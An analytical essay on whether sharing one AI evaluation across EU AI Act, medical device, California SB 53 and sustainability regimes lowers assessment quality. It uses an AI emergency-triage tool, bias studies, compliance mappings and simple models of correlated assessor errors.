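# Does assessment quality fall when one AI safety evaluation serves many regulators?

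## The question, and what counts as a loss of quality

AI developers often have to show their test results to more than one body. A company that sells in the European Union may owe evidence to the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act, its industry's regulator, the readers of its sustainability report and whoever holds it to its voluntary safety promises. Each belongs to a separate regime, meaning a set of rules or commitments with its own authority or audience and its own questions. A separate report for every regime costs money, so developers have a reason to prepare a single report for all of them. A report that serves two or more regimes is a shared assessment.

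Sharing one evaluation among several regulators could lower its quality if the developer tests only what every regulator asks for, and only as deeply as the least demanding one accepts (lowest-common-denominator testing). Sharing could also raise quality, because a developer who no longer pays for the same test four times can afford to do it well once. Finding out which happens requires a definition of quality and something to compare the shared assessment with.

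### A triage tool and its file

Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. American hospitals mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), and some are now piloting language models to help with triage, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026). Suppose a company takes a general-purpose language model from a large laboratory and builds it into software that reads a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. The software proposes a severity level, and a nurse accepts or changes it.

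In the EU, this company would probably face both medical device law and the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can become "high-risk", the class that carries heavy duties under the AI Act. The first, through product law, covers AI in products that need an outside check before sale. The second is a list of sensitive uses, and the Commission's examples include a system that ranks emergency department patients without making any clinical assessment. A tool that gives clinical guidance on individual patients is likely to be a medical device too. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) points out that device law and the AI Act both apply in that case. The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding, but a cautious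 company would plan for both laws.

It would like to prepare one file. Four different things might go into it, and people often confuse their names.

An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a model or system does. For example, the company runs past cases through the tool and compares the severity levels it assigns with what happened to the patients. An impact assessment is a written analysis of how the tool's use may affect people, rights or the environment, such as who waits longer when it errs. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, before sale, that the product meets legal requirements. Under the AI Act, it is carried out either by the developer, through internal control, or by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state designates for the purpose (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*).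 An audit is a check of records, processes or results against stated criteria, normally by an outsider. AI researchers use the word more loosely. Young and Matthews, for example, call their study of triage models a "fairness audit", though by these definitions it is an evaluation.

### Three forms of reuse

The company can reuse its file in three ways:

- Same report, same verdict. An assessor concludes that the tool is safe enough, and the company sends the report with its conclusion to every authority. Nobody reopens the question.
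- Same evidence, separate judgements. Every authority receives the same test results and decides by its own threshold whether they suffice.
- One authority accepts another's decision. A regulator abroad admits the tool because the first regulator did, perhaps without looking at the results at all.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that regulators should share evidence but judge it separately. He is writing about the most capable general-purpose models, but the proposal would also suit a triage tool. Every report would include a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the work met its own standard without commissioning it again. Christoph distinguishes this from full mutual recognition,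 in which regulators accept the decision itself. Regulators call it reliance when one authority gives weight to an assessment made by or for another but still decides for itself. EU legislators allowed some reuse in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and medical device regulators in several countries already share a single audit.

The difference matters because it affects how mistakes spread. Regulators that adopt an assessor's verdict also adopt the assessor's idea of "safe enough" and any error made in reaching the verdict. A regulator that judges the evidence for itself can at least notice that a test is missing and ask for it. But it cannot judge results that nobody collected, so separate judgements only partly protect against an inadequate set of tests.

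### Four parts of quality

A claim that quality fell could mean several things, and a shared assessment may improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

Compliance with the prescribed format is the easiest aspect of quality to measure, because a researcher can count how many of the required items the file contains in the required form. But much of a file can be complete without anyone having tested the product. Buscemi and colleagues divide verification into controls (such as documents, procedures and safeguards) and tests, which measure how a system behaves. The seven methods they list for checking human oversight are all controls, including confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. A triage tool could satisfy all seven even if busy nurses approved its mistakes without checking them.

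Detection of real faults is harder to measure, because somebody has to know which faults were there to find. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study that used records from two American emergency departments. Researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival and asked three language models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and which should be seen first. All three models did well above chance on neutral records. The researchers then added single details to the records. When the sicker patient was described as a frequent visitor to the emergency department, the models switched their choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. A psychiatric history had about the same effect. A company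 that tested only the neutral records would have had an honest, favourable result to file and would have left the fault in its product.

What testers find also depends on which part of the product they test. The company in the example would be tempted to include the laboratory's own tests of the underlying model, since they already exist. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, show why that may not be enough. They built triage teams in which five copies of a model discuss a case before committing to a severity level. They tried five families of model and four patterns of communication on 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's stated race. In all 20 combinations the team's final decisions gave Black patients more urgent levels on average than otherwise identical white patients. Every model had at least one pattern of communication that matched or widened the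 gap it showed when answering alone, and the pattern differed from model to model. So a test of the model by itself could not have told a hospital how large the gap would be in the finished system. (The UT Southwestern team, with different models and a different task, found no consistent harm from adding race. Neither result can stand in for a test of the company's own tool.)

Fitness for use is whether an assessment answers the question that a particular authority must decide. Here a file with every box filled can still fail badly. Young and Matthews tested five models on 9,346 pairs of written cases, each pair describing the same patient once as a man and once as a woman. They looked at two properties that both go by the name of fairness:

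- Calibration: patients at the same severity level should go on to need hospital admission equally often, whatever their sex. In symbols, P(admitted | level s, woman) = P(admitted | level s, man).
- Invariance: the same patient should get the same level as a woman and as a man, or level(case, woman) = level(case, man).

DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to perfect on calibration, with a gap of 0.013 between the sexes, but did poorly on invariance. When its answers for the male and female versions of a patient differed, it gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Both results can be true because calibration compares groups of different patients, while invariance compares two versions of the same patient. A bias against women in some cases can leave the group averages almost unchanged.

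If the company reports the calibration figure in its file under a heading such as "bias testing", the file complies with a prescribed format that asks for a bias test with a method, a dataset and a result. A device regulator can use the figure to check whether level 2 means the same medical risk for women and men. But an equality authority that wants to know whether women wait longer because they are women would find a reassuring figure that doesn't answer its question, even though nothing in the file is false.

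Headline accuracy has the same weakness. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models together reached 89.11% accuracy, but 25 of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care. A tool that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that set. In a clinic where one patient in twenty is that ill, the same tool would score 5%. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, reports that the best of 16 models triaged 72.1% of synthetic cases correctly and matched an existing algorithm on 56.1% of real ones. The second figure measures agreement, not correctness, since the existing algorithm may itself be wrong.

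A hospital using an AI triage tool has to choose a threshold, the point at which the tool classifies a patient as urgent. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of AI triage in adults and found an AUC of 0.874, which is high. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen one who does not. It averages over all thresholds, but the hospital will use only one. A hospital short of beds needs estimates of missed cases and false alarms more than it needs the AUC. Ashour and El-Banna project 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, though these figures depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness.

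Independence of errors concerns several assessments taken together. Suppose two assessors each miss a given fault with probability p, and that the company fixes whatever either of them finds. The fault survives only if both miss it, which happens with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.3 and no correlation, the fault survives 9% of the time. If both assessors use the same dataset and the same method, r approaches 1 and the fault survives 30% of the time, so the second assessor has added nothing. Wang and colleagues observed something similar inside their triage teams. Discussion can remove one member's odd mistake, but it did not remove a bias that every member shared. Several authorities reading one file are in much the same position, however carefully each of them reads. Separate files need not be independent either. Christoph notes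 that qualified AI evaluators are few, and two regimes may well end up with reports from the same small group of people.

### The missing comparison

A shared assessment should be judged against the separate assessments that developers would actually have made, which may be thin, late or absent, rather than against an ideal set in which each is thorough, punctual and suited to its reader.

Whether pooling lowers quality depends on the separate assessments it replaces. Suppose the company pools its two budgets into one better assessment that misses the fault 10% of the time (an invented figure, like the 30% above). Two fully independent assessments would both miss it 9% of the time, so the pooled one is very slightly worse. If the separate assessors' misses are correlated by even 0.05, the pooled one is slightly better. If one of the two separate assessments would never have happened, pooling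 cuts the risk of missing the fault from 30% to 10%.

A company selling a triage tool today may have no separate AI Act assessment for a shared file to replace. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules for listed uses such as triage apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers are supposed to follow, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The European Union cites the late standards and late national frameworks for conformity assessment among its reasons for amending the Act. In 2028 the company may have a separate assessment, so a shared file that looked like a gain in 2026 could by then be a loss.

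People who judge the tool itself face the same choice of standard. It fails when compared with perfect triage, but a flawed tool may still improve on existing practice. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which about a third of the most urgent cases were assigned the wrong triage level under existing practice.

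Researchers cannot observe the assessments a company would have made if it had chosen differently about sharing. They also cannot simply compare companies that share with companies that don't, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Careful developers with good tests have more reason to share, but so do careless developers trying to save money. A convincing study needs random assignment, a rule change that companies did not choose, or a second, independent check of finished work.

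Such studies exist, mostly outside AI. Economists have studied financial rules that use one figure for a second official purpose, and experimenters have varied who pays auditors and who checks them. Inspectors have re-examined finished audits, and device regulators have reviewed their joint programmes. On AI, there are legal texts, theoretical arguments, studies of model cards (the documents developers publish about their models) and interviews with people who write assessments. None of these AI studies compares a shared assessment with the separate ones it replaced, so any estimate of the effect on AI has to rely on evidence from other industries.

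## What each set of rules asks for, and where reuse is allowed

A company that sells an AI triage tool as a medical device in the EU will have to put its evidence for device law and for the AI Act into a single file. Other kinds of reuse are optional, and a few rules excuse a company from one duty if it has met a similar duty elsewhere. The differences bear on quality, because under some clauses the company still has to answer every regulator's questions, while under others a question can drop out. (Legal texts show what developers must or may do. They can't show how well anyone does it.)

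### One file for device law and the AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws. Medical device law is in Section A, so the AI Act's requirements apply directly to the triage tool, on top of those in device law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Under Article 8(2), the company may build the Act's tests, reports and documents into the ones that device law already requires, though it remains responsible for complying fully with both. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) let it do the same with its risk management and its quality management system. Article 11(2), however, requires the company to draw up one set of technical documentation containing everything the AI Act requires and everything device law requires.

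The file must contain every item that the AI Act or the device law requires. Lowest-common-denominator testing would produce the items that both laws require, and a company that filed only those would break the law.

But a list of items doesn't settle how thorough each test has to be. Article 9(8) requires testing before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has defined in advance and that suit the product's purpose. The company could set the acceptable rate of missed emergencies at whatever its device assessor will tolerate, then use the same figure for the AI Act. So a company that wants to do the minimum has more freedom to limit how thoroughly it tests each item than to limit which items it tests.

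Device authorities and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives on AI, have issued joint guidance on combining the two laws, announced in the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) in June 2025. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), makers can add AI Act controls to their existing quality system, documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring after sale, provided they still cover both sets of requirements in full. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the guidance recommends a single set of documentation, but Article 11(2) makes it compulsory. The firm also reports that makers should show that they validated their training data within the device's own studies. One well-designed clinical study could therefore supply evidence for both laws.

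The conformity assessment is shared too. Under Article 43(3), the company follows the procedure in device law, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The same applies to a medical device whose use is also on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. If a tool isn't a medical device, then for most listed uses, including triage, the developer checks its own compliance without a notified body.

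Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this borrowing of procedures. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but write in their own names. They accept that the Commission had a reason for the design, since it aimed in 2020 to avoid assessing the same product twice. But they object that AI in a product becomes high-risk by this route only if the product's own law requires an outside check, and legislators wrote those laws with other hazards in mind. A product can be mechanically harmless and still contain AI that makes dangerous mistakes. They also doubt that procedures designed for lifts, toys or radio equipment suit the assessment of AI.

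Jacobs and colleagues analysed the Act before this year's amendments. The new Article 43(3) also requires the assessor to examine the AI quality management system, which closes one gap in the text. But the Act still relies on product law to decide which products need an outside check, so the first objection stands. That objection matters little for the triage tool, because most AI medical devices need a notified body anyway, but it matters more for AI in products that their makers may certify themselves.

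### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Device makers had hoped for a single set of rules. MedTech Europe, their trade association, says Parliament supported moving the AI requirements wholly into device law, but the member states preferred parallel requirements and prevailed. Machinery got the treatment device makers wanted. The Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028, and most of the AI Act will then not apply to machines directly.

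The new Article 2(13) could relieve device makers of some duplicate duties. It allows the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties for products under Section A if the product law gives equivalent or higher protection on the point concerned and the limitation does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties are limited and for which systems. Until it does, makers have to meet both sets of rules, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

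This power goes further than a shared file because it can shorten the list A itself. Suppose the Commission decided that device law's requirement for clinical evidence gave protection equivalent to the AI Act's duty to examine data for bias. The triage company could then drop its discrimination check if its clinical results were good overall. The second condition should prevent that, and there is no sign that the Commission intends it. But the outcome depends on how officials compare two protections that may have the same name but different content.

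Under Article 42(3), a high-risk system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, already counts as satisfying the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This applies only to the requirements covered by the maker's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act. The triage company can't use this rule because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices.

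The amendments also affect assessors. For now, notified bodies for medical devices may assess the AI requirements without a separate AI Act designation, if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, the association of these bodies, expects that an entirely new designation may be unavoidable, and stresses that the integrated procedure for devices is unchanged. In the meantime, some assessors will have long experience with devices but little with AI, which sharing a procedure does not fix.

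A standard that covers both the AI Act and product law may influence testing more than any of these clauses. The Commission must ask the European standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with both together, and its stated aims include less duplicate testing and lower costs. Once such a standard exists, most companies will probably test to it, because a product that follows an officially referenced standard is legally presumed to conform. If the committee that writes the standard accepts a shallow test, that test will become normal across the industry, even though every manufacturer's documentation is complete.

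The Omnibus also covers reuse by the authorities. For AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, authorities are to start with the risk assessments and audits the platform has already produced under the Digital Services Act. They may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, although the company can reuse its own work freely.

The arrangement for devices may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Member states were still examining the proposal in June 2026, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*.

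### The hospital's own assessments

Hospitals have duties that the company cannot carry out for them. Under Article 27, public bodies and private bodies that provide public services must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system from the AI Act's list. A hospital has to describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The hospital sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

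In "similar cases" the hospital may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the company, and it must update anything that has changed. Article 27 does not define "similar". Two city hospitals with the same kinds of patients and the same staffing might qualify. A rural hospital with one nurse on duty at night is a doubtful case, because it may lack the oversight that the first hospital described.

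The Omnibus changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment, which hospitals must already carry out if they process sensitive patient data on a large scale. The old Article 27(4) treated the rights assessment as a complement to the data protection assessment. Under the new version, a hospital that has met some of its Article 27 duties in the data protection assessment may copy the relevant parts into the rights assessment or refer to them. That is sensible where the content is the same, such as a list of the patient groups involved. But a data protection assessment can thoroughly cover who sees patients' psychiatric histories and barely mention which patients wait longer because of those histories.

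Reusing the company's instructions also increases the risk of repeating a mistake. Article 26(9) requires the hospital to use them in its data protection assessment, and Article 27 requires it to take them into account in its rights assessment. Suppose the company's instructions include evidence of good calibration between the sexes but omit that the tool fails on invariance, sometimes giving a woman a less urgent level than an otherwise identical man. Both of the hospital's assessments could repeat the omission. All three documents would then agree, but an official would be wrong to take this as confirmation, because both assessments relied on the instructions.

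Equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain the company's documentation through the market surveillance authority. They also keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly. Asking directly may be more useful, since the documentation will cover only what the company chose or had to test.

### Tests of the underlying model

The triage tool runs on a laboratory's general-purpose model, which the AI Act regulates separately from the tool. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as distinct regulatory objects, often with different companies responsible for each. All providers of general-purpose models must document them for companies that build on them, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk if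 training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

Laboratories can show how they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter concentrates on four hazards: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. A laboratory could therefore follow the code fully without learning whether its model gives frequent emergency department visitors too low a priority. The Omnibus clarifies that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, although laboratories may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

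The triage company can get more than the published results, because Article 25(4) requires it and the laboratory to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. If the company instead adapts a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a triage tool, the original developer must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A laboratory that has specified this can decline to help, and the company must then test the adapted system with whatever access it has or choose another supplier.

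California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report with each new model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 explicitly accepts a model card or system card as the report if it contains the required information. It also allows the state to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. Both provisions therefore allow reuse without weakening the state's requirements.

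Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, contained a broader clause. A company or hospital using such a system could satisfy the law with an impact assessment made for another law, provided it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". The legislature later postponed the law to allow time to revise it, so the clause is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to present duties. Under this wording, the company or hospital first judges whether the assessment is similar enough, and it has an interest in deciding that it is. Unless someone checks that judgement, companies and hospitals will tend to use the less demanding assessment.

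Voluntary commitments can be even looser. If a laboratory promises to hire an outside auditor before anyone has written standards for the audit, the auditor may have few criteria except those the laboratory already uses for other purposes. An audit of internal controls examines how the company manages risk, not how its model behaves in an emergency department.

### What a sustainability report could take from the tests

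The European Sustainability Reporting Standards apply to companies, not products. The EU has been cutting them back, and has limited mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. A start-up that makes a triage tool would probably not have to report, but the laboratory or a large private hospital group might.

Energy is the easiest item to reuse. Suppose an evaluation finds that the tool uses 0.3 watt-hours per patient (an invented figure). At two million patients a year, that comes to 600 kilowatt-hours. The evaluation supplies only the per-patient figure. The reporting company needs its energy sources and its total consumption, including training runs, idle servers and offices, and would normally take these from meters and bills. If the model runs in another firm's data centre, the electricity may belong in that firm's energy figures and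 appear in the hospital's report only as emissions from its suppliers.

The standards also cover a company's own workers, workers elsewhere in its supply chain, and consumers and end-users. A test of whether tired nurses notice the tool's mistakes could inform a hospital group's account of risks to patients and working conditions. For the triage company, the same nurses are users of its product. Neither company could learn from the test how much the people who labelled the training data are paid, or how patients can complain. The test also wouldn't show which effects are "material", meaning important enough to report. Each company must judge that by looking at its whole business, and may conclude that a serious fault in one small product doesn't need to be reported.

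### The same words, different questions

The table shows how the main regimes apply to the triage tool. The rules in some rows apply to the hospital or laboratory rather than the company that makes the tool.

| Regime | What needs examining | Effects on whom | Threshold | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | Safety and clinical performance | The patients the tool is meant for | Benefits outweigh risks, given current medical knowledge | Before sale, then updates during use and yearly audits by the notified body |
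| AI Act, high-risk duties | Data, accuracy, robustness, security and human oversight | People in the setting where hospitals will use it | The company's own, fixed in advance to suit the purpose | Before sale, then monitoring; again after a substantial modification |
| AI Act, rights assessment | Harm from one hospital's use | Groups affected at that hospital | No number; the hospital describes risks and remedies | Before first use, with updates when facts change |
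| Data protection law | Risks from processing personal data | People whose data the tool processes | The hospital consults the authority if high risk remains | Before processing, with a review when risks change |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Severe hazards of the underlying model | The public | Under the Code, the laboratory's own acceptance criteria | Before release and throughout the model's life |
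| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from the model | The public | The laboratory's own | With each new model; yearly review of the safety framework |
| EU sustainability standards | Energy use, effects on workers and end-users | People across the company's operations and supply chain | Whether the effect is material | Yearly |

The first two rows have the most in common. Both require the same description of the tool's purpose and version, and both can use the same clinical test results if the test patients resemble those in the hospitals that will buy the tool. The company can also run one quality management system and keep one archive. Record-keeping is especially easy to share because keeping records for the longest required period satisfies all the shorter requirements.

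Elsewhere the overlap is often in name only:

- **Robustness.** In Article 15 of the AI Act it means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly when people or other systems interact with the tool. A laboratory may use the word for how well its model's safeguards withstand attempts to extract dangerous instructions. A strong result on the second gives no assurance that the tool copes with a mistyped blood pressure.
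- **Bias.** Article 10 requires companies to examine their datasets for biases that could harm health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 13 asks for performance figures on particular groups only "when appropriate". Neither article says whether to test calibration or invariance, so "bias testing" can mean either.
- **Accuracy.** The company must state the tool's accuracy and the metric it used. As with the urology test cases, the figure may not hold for a hospital with a different mix of patients.
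- **Incident.** A "serious incident" under the AI Act can be a breach of fundamental rights or damage to the environment. Device law is concerned with death, serious deterioration in health and threats to public health. SB 53 looks for critical safety incidents of a much rarer kind. A single incident log could serve all of them only if staff recorded events by the broadest definition and then sorted them for each authority.

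### What a mapping can lose

Companies usually use a mapping, which links the requirements of several regimes to a common list of checks, rather than comparing legal texts one by one as this section has done. Centraleyes, which sells compliance software, offers one questionnaire for AI laws in the EU, South Korea, California, Colorado and China. But for the EU AI Act it names only the minimal and limited risk categories, so the triage company would learn little about its main obligations from a high score. Secure Controls Framework promotes a single set of controls that a company can use to meet the strictest applicable rule once.

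Following the strictest rule works when requirements lie on one scale. For example, keeping documents for ten years also satisfies a rule that requires five. But when two regimes measure different things, such as calibration and invariance, neither rule is stricter.

The case for mapping is still good. Buscemi and colleagues argue that companies struggle to turn the AI Act's abstract duties into things they can check, and that results are hard to compare when everyone improvises separately. They group the Act's duties under eleven headings, split each into smaller requirements and attach specific checks, with a source for each. For robustness and safety, they list seven checks, five of them tests. These include stress tests, detecting changes in the incoming data, deliberate fault injection and attempted attacks on the system. A regulator can see which of the seven a company has done and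 ask for the others. Buscemi and colleagues admit that they gave up some technical detail so that lawyers, auditors and engineers could all use the same scheme. They don't present it as exhaustive, and they allow for other ways of dividing the duties.

Min, Lee and Kwak (2026) go much further in *Cross-Assessment & Verification for Evaluation (CAVe) Framework for AI Risk and Compliance*. They combine the EU AI Act, the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and two international standards from ISO and IEC, keeping only the requirements that all four documents share and that a developer can measure on a model: accuracy, robustness, privacy and fairness. They left out safety, transparency and accountability because they judged them too hard to measure consistently, but they call them important and plan to add them later. The score also omits human oversight. It therefore doesn't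 cover everything the four documents require, and Min and colleagues say they chose a minimal set.

Their method converts each measurement into a number from 0 to 1, scores it against a minimum, averages the scores for each framework and then averages the frameworks into one index. They tried it on a spam filter and on a model for reading chest X-rays:

| Indicator | Measure for the spam filter | Measure for the X-ray model | X-ray value | X-ray score |
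|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of messages classified correctly | AUC for pneumonia | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after garbling 10% of characters | Spread between the best- and worst-detected findings | 0.797 | 0.494 |
| Fairness | Gap in false alarms between short and long messages | Largest gap in detection rates between patient groups | 0.907 | 0.768 |
| Privacy | Gap between accuracy in training and in testing | Assumed risk of identifying someone in the training data | 0.750 | 0.375 |

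"Robustness" means two unrelated things in this paper. On the X-ray measure, a model that detected every disease equally badly would score as perfectly robust. Min and colleagues compare the accuracy figure with a 90% accuracy requirement, but the figure is an AUC, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. They took the X-ray figures from separate published studies rather than testing one model on all four indicators, so the index describes a system that nobody has evaluated as a whole.

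Each X-ray score is (value − 0.6) / 0.4, where 0.6 is the minimum and any lower value scores zero. The four scores average 0.514 under both the NIST framework and the international standards. For the EU, Min and colleagues deduct a fifth of the privacy score for insufficient documentation, which lowers the average to 0.495. With half the weight on the EU, the index is 0.505, which is a fail.

The three frameworks, in other words, differ by a single deduction. Even if the EU's weight went from zero to 100%, the index would move by less than 0.02. The choice of minimum matters far more. Min and colleagues scored the spam filter without the 0.6 minimum, and by that method the X-ray model would have reached 0.787, just short of the 0.80 pass mark they set for the filter. (It would still have failed overall, because they also apply a separate veto for low accuracy.)

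An average also lets strength in one area offset failure in another. A system with a fairness score of zero and perfect scores on the other three gets 0.75. In one worked example, Min and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.7, so this system would pass unless the rules included a veto for fairness. The triage tool might not even lose points for fairness. If its maker measured fairness by the gap in calibration between the sexes, the model with a gap of 0.013 would get 0.987 before scoring, and the index would not reflect its poor result on invariance.

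## Theory: why sharing an assessment could lower or raise its quality

The law specifies which items the triage company's file must contain, but mostly leaves the company to decide how thoroughly to test each one. That choice depends on what tests cost, how closely regulators read the file and how much a favourable result is worth. Economists and engineers have modelled such choices, mostly for schools, lenders, government agencies and credit ratings. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that there is plenty of room for similar models of AI evaluation. It also warns that any one model is likely to omit something important and may mislead people who take it at face value. A model with invented numbers can show the direction of an effect and what it depends on, but not its size.

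### Which questions get an answer

Suppose three regimes ask 10, 8 and 6 questions about the triage tool. Four questions are on all three lists and one is on two of them, so there are 15 different questions. A company that tests only the common four answers 40% of the first regime's list, 50% of the second's and 67% of the third's. If it tests all 15, it answers every regime's full list and still runs nine fewer tests than the 24 it would need for three separate files.

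Which of these it chooses depends on what happens when an answer is missing. Say that each test costs €10,000, and that a regulator who notices a gap delays the sale, which costs the company €50,000. Let d be the chance that a regulator notices a gap in its own list, and m the number of regulators who will rely on the test. The company runs the test if

m × d × €50,000 > €10,000.

In separate files, each test serves one regulator, so m is always 1. In a shared file, m is 3 for the common questions.

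| Chance of noticing a gap | Separate files | Shared file |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Every question answered | All 15 questions answered |
| 15% | No questions answered | 5 answered: the common four and the one on two lists |
| 8% | No questions answered | The common 4 answered |

In this model, sharing never reduces the number of questions the company answers as long as regulators read as closely as before. It can increase the number, because one test now satisfies several regulators. Coverage falls if sharing makes regulators less attentive. If each assumes that the others have checked the file, and the chance of noticing a gap drops from 25% to 8%, the company goes from answering every question to answering only the four common ones. Lowest-common-denominator testing therefore requires both a shared file and inattentive regulators. The AI Act forbids a file that answers only the common questions,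 but the ban has little effect if nobody looks for the missing answers.

The opposite outcome, in which the strictest regulator sets the standard for everyone, is most likely for depth of testing. If the three regulators want results on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 past cases, one study of 2,000 cases satisfies them all. Two get more testing than they asked for, and the company would save nothing by running smaller studies for them.

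Answering the longest list of questions would not satisfy every regulator, since a company that answered all 10 would cover at most five of the eight on the next longest list. Even for depth, the strictest regulator sets the standard only if the company needs its approval. If the extra 1,000 cases cost more than that regulator's market is worth, the company will leave the market and the next strictest regulator will set the standard. Leaving is easiest when the strictest regime is a voluntary commitment.

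### Losing the second look

An evaluation can cover a question and still miss a fault. Suppose each evaluation catches a given fault 60% of the time. One shared evaluation would miss it 40% of the time, while three independent evaluations would all miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

That comparison flatters separate evaluations, whose errors are rarely independent. Suppose that with probability one half the three have the same blind spot, so that they all catch the fault or all miss it, and that otherwise their errors are independent. They then miss it with probability

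0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.064 = 23.2%.

Sharing still lowers assessment quality here, but by much less. Adding more evaluators of the same kind wouldn't help much either, because even a thousand would all miss the fault 20% of the time.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how many independent opinions a group of auditors is worth. If there are n auditors and the correlation between their misses is r, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). In the example r is 0.5, so three evaluations count as 1.5, and no number of them could count as more than 2. (The formula concerns the spread of the auditors' average result. Judged by the chance that all of them miss a fault, the three are worth slightly more, about 1.6.)

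Ghanem and Al-Bander mainly study AI systems that audit other AI systems. They borrow a method from reliability engineering, where the "beta factor" is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In their model, an auditor and the system it audits may share an underlying model, training data or software tools, and each shared part can make both fail together. Some faults go undetected however many auditors of this kind a company adds, and a single auditor built from different parts can do better than the whole group.

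Three studies give some evidence of how strong such correlations are. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.44. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. None of these studies looked at safety evaluations for regulators, but they suggest that 6.4% is optimistic.

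Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from the same specification. Regulators that ask different questions at least give their evaluators different specifications. A common technical standard would remove that difference, even if each regulator still commissioned its own test.

A weaker evaluation can be more useful than a stronger one if it tends to miss different faults from the evaluations already in use. Dung and Mai (2025) make this argument about techniques for keeping AI systems safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, though they leave safety evaluations out of their analysis. Suppose a regulator already has an evaluation that misses 40% of faults and can add one more. One candidate misses only 20%, but the first evaluation misses all of those too, so together they miss 20%. The other candidate misses 45%, but its errors are unrelated to the first evaluation's,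 so together they miss 18%.

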